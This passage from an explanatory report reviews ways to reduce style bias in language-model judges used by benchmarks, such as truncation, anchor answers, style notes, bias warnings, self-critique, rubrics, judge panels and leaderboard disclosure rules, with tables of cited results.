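It would make more sense there to leave the empathy score alone and control for warmth only in scores such as depth of insight, where a kind tone shouldn't count. The judge would have to score each criterion separately, because a correction can't adjust part of a single overall verdict.

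### Changing the text that the judge receives

Another approach is to remove the difference in style before judging, most simply by cutting every answer to the same maximum length. Text beyond the limit then can't raise a score, but the cut also removes useful content, as the judges noticed in Soumik's test of shortened answers. Truncation could also increase the effect of a warm prompt, because if an answer opens with three sentences of sympathy and then gives advice, the cut removes the advice.

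Hu and colleagues instead propose AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with an anchor answer from the same length interval, so neither loses any text. One could try the same with tone by giving the anchor the style instruction too. If both answers are equally warm, warmth is less likely to affect the judge's choice. But the comparison would then measure how well the models answer when told to be warm, which may differ from how they behave by default.

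A more ambitious method would be to extract the claims and advice from each answer, restate them plainly, and have the judge compare only those. A program can reliably do something similar for formatting, and Soumik recommends making formatting uniform before comparing models. A language model would have to do the rewriting needed to remove tone, and it might correct mistakes or drop important qualifications. The plain version would also be useless for judging emotional support, where the wording is part of the help.

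Ji and colleagues built a module called SciStyleExtractor, which gives the judge a note about the text's style. The note identifies the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral writing, and includes instructions for avoiding its influence. The judge reads this note along with the original idea, which the module doesn't rewrite.

They compared the module with asking the judge to consider style before scoring, and with notes from a general-purpose language model. The table gives averages for the four general-purpose judges. Lower is better for the Style Bias Index, and higher is better for the other two measures.

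| Method | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Asked to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes from a general-purpose model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes from the trained module | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The trained module made the judges much better at recognising strong ideas, but it reduced the effect of style by only about a tenth. A benchmark that used it would still score the same idea differently depending on its wording.

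A correction can appear to work while making things worse. When judges used the notes from the general-purpose model, strong ideas written plainly usually scored higher than weak ideas written persuasively. But the effect of style on marks nearly doubled, probably because the judges marked down anything that the notes described as rhetorical. Ji and colleagues call this overcorrection. A similar note about warmth might lead a judge to penalise a kind answer whose advice is sound.

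Ji and colleagues tested the module on the styles in their own benchmark, such as grand or overconfident descriptions of research, but not on warm answers or conversations.

### Warning the judge

Benchmark designers can also change the judge's instructions. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to do this. One adds a warning about a particular bias to the grading prompt. The other asks the judge, after it gives a verdict, to consider whether the bias influenced that verdict and then decide again.

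Two of their tests involve tone. In one, they used 500 science questions to test whether judges prefer positively framed answers. In the other, they made wrong answers sound certain ("It is definitively established that...") and right answers sound hesitant. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

| Judge and test | Standard prompt (%) | With a warning (%) | With self-critique (%) |
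|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, positive tone | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, positive tone | 86.2 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B, positive tone | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, confident tone | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, confident tone | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B, confident tone | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

Self-critique helped in all six rows, usually by 3 or 4 percentage points. The warning helped in four. Both are easy to add to an existing benchmark, although self-critique requires extra calls to the judge.

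These results don't show how much of the tone effect remains. Yin and colleagues report accuracy only for the altered answers, so some of the errors may be ones the judge would have made anyway. A second look might also fix mistakes unrelated to tone. When Claude was asked to look for "any systematic bias", with no mention of tone, its accuracy on the positive-tone test was 90.2%, slightly higher than with the specific critique.

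The questions also had right answers that the judge could check its verdict against. Yin and colleagues note that nobody has validated the method on subjective tasks such as open-ended conversation, where people are most likely to ask a model to be warmer or more challenging.

### Narrower criteria and panels of judges

More detailed criteria don't necessarily help. Soumik gave judges a rubric with separate marks for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. This changed their agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by at most about 2 percentage points. Asking judges to reason step by step did more to reduce their preference for markdown, which fell from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4.

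Combining the rubric and the reasoning with a second judgment of the answers in reverse order raised Claude's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5%. But its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A benchmark developer who checked only agreement would have missed the remaining style bias.

Criteria probably need to name something the judge can check. In the invented scene about the missed birthday dinner, "appropriate validation and/or challenge" leaves plenty of room for a kind tone to influence the mark, much more than a question like "Does the answer point out that one absence doesn't prove the sister never cared?" Such questions take work to write for every scene and can miss a good response that their writer didn't anticipate. Nobody seems to have tested whether they reduce the effect of a warm prompt.

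A panel of several judges can cancel out biases that differ between them. Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro and got a rank correlation with Chatbot Arena of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo alone and 0.95 for Gemini alone. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 Turbo alone ranked OpenAI's models an average of 0.6 places too high and Anthropic's 0.8 too low. The panel ranked OpenAI's models 0.4 places too low and Anthropic's 0.4 too high.

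But averaging can't remove a preference that most of the judges share. Soumik's five judges disagreed about length, so their preference for longer answers averaged only +0.18, but their preference for markdown still averaged +0.53. Warmth may be more like markdown, since all three judges gave GPT-5 higher marks when it listened instead of advising. Those gains may well be deserved, but averaging the judges' scores wouldn't have removed them even if they were undeserved.

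### Rules about prompts and published style probes

Benchmark operators can prevent developers from gaining an advantage with a system prompt by running every model themselves, with the same system prompt or none. This works best for models that anyone can download, since a company that provides access only through its own service could add hidden instructions. It doesn't correct for a style learned in training, such as that of the customised version of Llama 4.

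Disclosure rules could cover that case, at least in part. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena promised to update its policies to prevent a repeat of the confusion over Llama 4. In a later reply to Singh and colleagues, published by Arena, it said it planned to state clearly that all companies may test several variants before release, and to label retired models more clearly. These measures concern private testing and which models are listed. A search found no leaderboard that requires developers to publish the system prompt behind a score.

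Disclosing style instructions would let readers see when a ranking compares a model told to be warm with one given no instruction, but it wouldn't change the score. To show how much difference the instruction made, the leaderboard would also have to publish a full style probe of each model.

Testing all five versions of the system prompt on Arena-Hard takes 5,000 judgments, which would cost only about $1.25 at the price Lushtaku and colleagues report for Gemma 4 31B. Generating the answers would add to that cost, and blind human ratings would cost far more, so a leaderboard might run the full probe on only a few models.

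Readers could then compare the gap between two models with the effect of an instruction. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval leaderboard, for example, Claude 2 scored 28.2% and Claude 2.1 scored 25.3%. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail added 5 points, enough to put it ahead of Claude 2. A leaderboard that published both figures could mark the two models as too close to rank.
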